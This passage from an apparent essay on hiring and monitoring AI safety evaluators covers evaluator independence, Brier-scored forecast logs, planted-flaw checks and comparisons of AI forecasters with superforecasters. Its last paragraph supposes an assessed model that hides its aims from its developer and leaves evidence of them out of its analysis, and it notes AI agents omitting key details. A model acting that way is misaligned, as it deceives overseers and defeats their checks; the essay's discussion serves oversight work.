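NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four teams seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who contact them but are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to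 people who aren't on the list.

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. When OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is a real protection, but readers still don't learn what the unconfirmed statement was.

The Gujarat reform stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Keeping evaluators and companies separate can be hard. For example, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four OpenAI assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety rules.

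A log of forecasts would be useful even when a developer restricts what evaluators can publish. The developer may have good reasons to remove technical evidence from a report, but a dated probability reveals almost none of it. Evaluators could deposit their forecasts with a third party and publish the scores later. METR already does something similar with its written judgements. When Anthropic planned changes to its February risk report, METR published an updated review alongside the original and listed the differences in an appendix.

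### A monitoring routine

An organisation that employs evaluators could monitor their judgement as follows.

1. **Log before the result.** For each checkable claim, evaluators write down a probability, the date, the evidence they have seen and what would settle the question. Someone else chooses most of the questions, and everyone on the team answers some of the same ones.
2. **Score once a year.** A colleague calculates each person's Brier scores and compares them with a reference forecast for the same questions, such as the team's average before any discussion.
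3. **Re-mark a sample blind.** The organisation draws one finished report in ten by lottery. A second evaluator gets the same evidence without the first one's name or conclusion, and judges how well it supports the claim.
4. **Plant a few known flaws.** Staff know that a handful of documents each year contain deliberate errors, but not which ones.
5. **Discuss the results in private.** Each evaluator sees their own record and talks through the largest misses.

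Planted flaws are the closest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, because the right answer is known. Blind re-marking shows only how much two evaluators agree, and both could be wrong.

One year's scores are mostly luck. Suppose ten equally good evaluators each log 12 unrelated claims in a year at 80%, and each claim really has an 80% chance of being true. A true claim scores 0.08 and a false one 1.28, and lower is better. There is about an even chance that at least one evaluator has no false claims and averages an excellent 0.08. There is about the same chance that at least one has five or more false claims and averages 0.58 or worse, which is worse than saying 50% every time. Managers who didn't know the ten were equally good would probably praise the first and worry about the second. Since a fair record needs at least 30 claims, pooling three years of scores makes more sense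 than ranking people on one.

Questions people choose themselves mislead in another way. For example, Nadia logs claims that hardly anyone disputes, while Paulo logs claims that split the team.

| | Claims logged | Evaluator's average Brier score | Reference forecast's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 20 at 95%, of which 19 come true | 0.095 | 0.095 (also says 95%) | 0 |
| Paulo | 20 at 70%, of which 15 come true | 0.38 | 0.50 (says 50%) | 0.12 |

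Nadia's score is four times better than Paulo's, but she has told her employer nothing new. The developer's own probability is often the best baseline for measuring what an evaluator adds. If the developer says a problem is 5% likely and the evaluator always agrees, the evaluator's gain over that baseline is zero, however good the raw score is.

ForecastBench, a public ranking that compares AI forecasting systems with human forecasters, has run into both problems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that about half of ForecastBench's prediction-market questions had a market price within five points of 0% or 100%, so they were nearly settled already. The superforecasters' published score also fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made their forecasts once, in 2024, and never changed them. The scale had shifted because it depends on how difficult the whole pool of questions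 is. An employer should therefore keep the original forecasts and recalculate the scores, rather than compare this year's published score with last year's.

The forecasting platform Metaculus deals with short records by ranking AI systems on their total score rather than their average. In its spring 2026 tournament, one system had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st because it had answered only 51 of 297 questions. Ranking by total score rewards answering more questions, which suits a tournament but not a job in which some evaluators spend months on one report. It is fairer to compare staff on a set of questions that they all answer.

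Scores should guide feedback and not pay, mainly because a bonus can make honest forecasts a bad strategy. Suppose ten evaluators all think a claim is 75% likely, and whoever scores best gets a prize. If nine of them report 75%, the tenth can report 80% and win outright if the claim is true. Reporting 75% would only give the tenth a share of the prize or a one-in-ten chance of it. The Brier score rewards honesty when evaluators want the best average score, but a prize for the top score gives them a reason to try to beat each other instead.

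Gujarat's auditors did get paid for accuracy in the second year, but they took many readings that engineers could check directly, and each auditor's pay depended on accuracy rather than on beating the others. Few of an evaluator's judgements can be scored, so basing pay only on those would give staff a reason to neglect the rest. The developer under review should also never see individual scores, since it could use them to request evaluators who tend to give low risk estimates.

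### AI systems against superforecasters

Evaluators can now get good forecasts from AI systems, which changes what employers need from evaluators. People argued at length in 2026 about how good those forecasts are.

Early in the year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led AI on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up around November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above them on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute cautioned that its results were more consistent with equal accuracy than with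 a clear AI lead.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison between superforecasters and AI systems. The comparison used a single round of superforecasters' forecasts from July 2024. They had worked mostly alone and updated little, although teamwork and updating are two of their main strengths. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying prediction markets, because one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

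Metaculus's tournaments answer the first objection, because its professional forecasters compete live on the same questions as the AI systems. They also answer part of the second, because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the systems. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative scores mean the AI systems were less accurate, a team of the ten best AI systems scored −20.03 against ten professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

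In Dominus's analysis of 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price that forecasters had been given. After correction for multiple tests, none was significantly more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both had seen the market prices, so copying may explain some of their accuracy.

The best AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers. Much less is known about how they do on the questions that matter most to evaluators. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. One example is "If the developer adds this safeguard, how likely is a serious incident?" Like human forecasters, AI forecasters also tend to underestimate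 AI progress. In summer 2026, both gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in that time.

An employer can therefore run an AI system on every logged question and use its answer as another reference forecast. Evaluators should write down their own probability first, then look at the system's and give a final one. After a year or two, the scores for all three sets of forecasts would show whether the evaluators improve on the system, whether the system improves on them, and whether they simply adopt its answer.

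### People who forecast with AI

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, the small study of three-person teams in Berkeley, also looked at which people work well with a language model. Each person entered their own probabilities for questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Afterwards, the researcher, Vivienne Ming, sorted the people who had a model into three groups by how they had used it. The scores below range from 0 to 2, and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

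| Forecasters | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.29 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.21 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.63 |
| Worked through the question with the model | 9 | 0.08 |
| Four models working alone, average | | 0.11 |
| Prediction market | | 0.07 |

People who asked the model to check a guess they had already made did worse than people with no AI, and worse than a coin flip, possibly because they took any partial agreement as a reason to be more certain. If the result holds up, it is a warning for evaluators, who may well use AI this way. But the group had nine people, who had worked in teams, so their errors were probably not independent. Ming also formed the groups after watching how people worked, so better forecasters may have chosen better methods.

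Without AI, people's accuracy correlated at 0.66 with intellectual humility and at about 0.45 with reasoning ability, curiosity and perspective-taking (the habit of seeing things from other people's point of view). With AI, the correlations were 0.25 for humility, about 0.1 for reasoning ability, 0.26 for curiosity and 0.32 for perspective-taking. Ming concludes that collaborative traits, not reasoning ability, determine who does well with AI.

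The figures support a weaker conclusion. Every trait predicted accuracy less well among people with AI, and the drop was larger for humility than for reasoning. Reasoning's correlation with accuracy was 0.45 without AI and 0.1 with it, but in groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. The correlation of 0.32 for perspective-taking is consistent with a true value anywhere from 0.02 to 0.57. Ming describes the study as a pilot and is preparing a larger one. Until its results are available, there is too little evidence to justify hiring evaluators on the basis of a perspective-taking questionnaire.

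The study gives employers a reason to test candidates both with and without AI. Candidates should first have to pass the supervised tests without AI. AI agents can leave out key details, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation, and someone who can't find a flaw in a safety report without help is unlikely to notice when an agent has missed it.

Candidates who pass should then do a second work sample with the AI tools that staff use, on the employer's computers, so that everyone has the same help. One of the documents can be an AI-written analysis with a planted mistake. The employer should also run the AI alone on the whole pack, because a candidate who only matches its score has added nothing. If evaluators use AI every day, this second test is closer to the job and should count for more when choosing among those who passed the first. The assistant should not be a model that the evaluators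 are assessing, since a model that hides its aims from its developer might also leave evidence of them out of its analysis.
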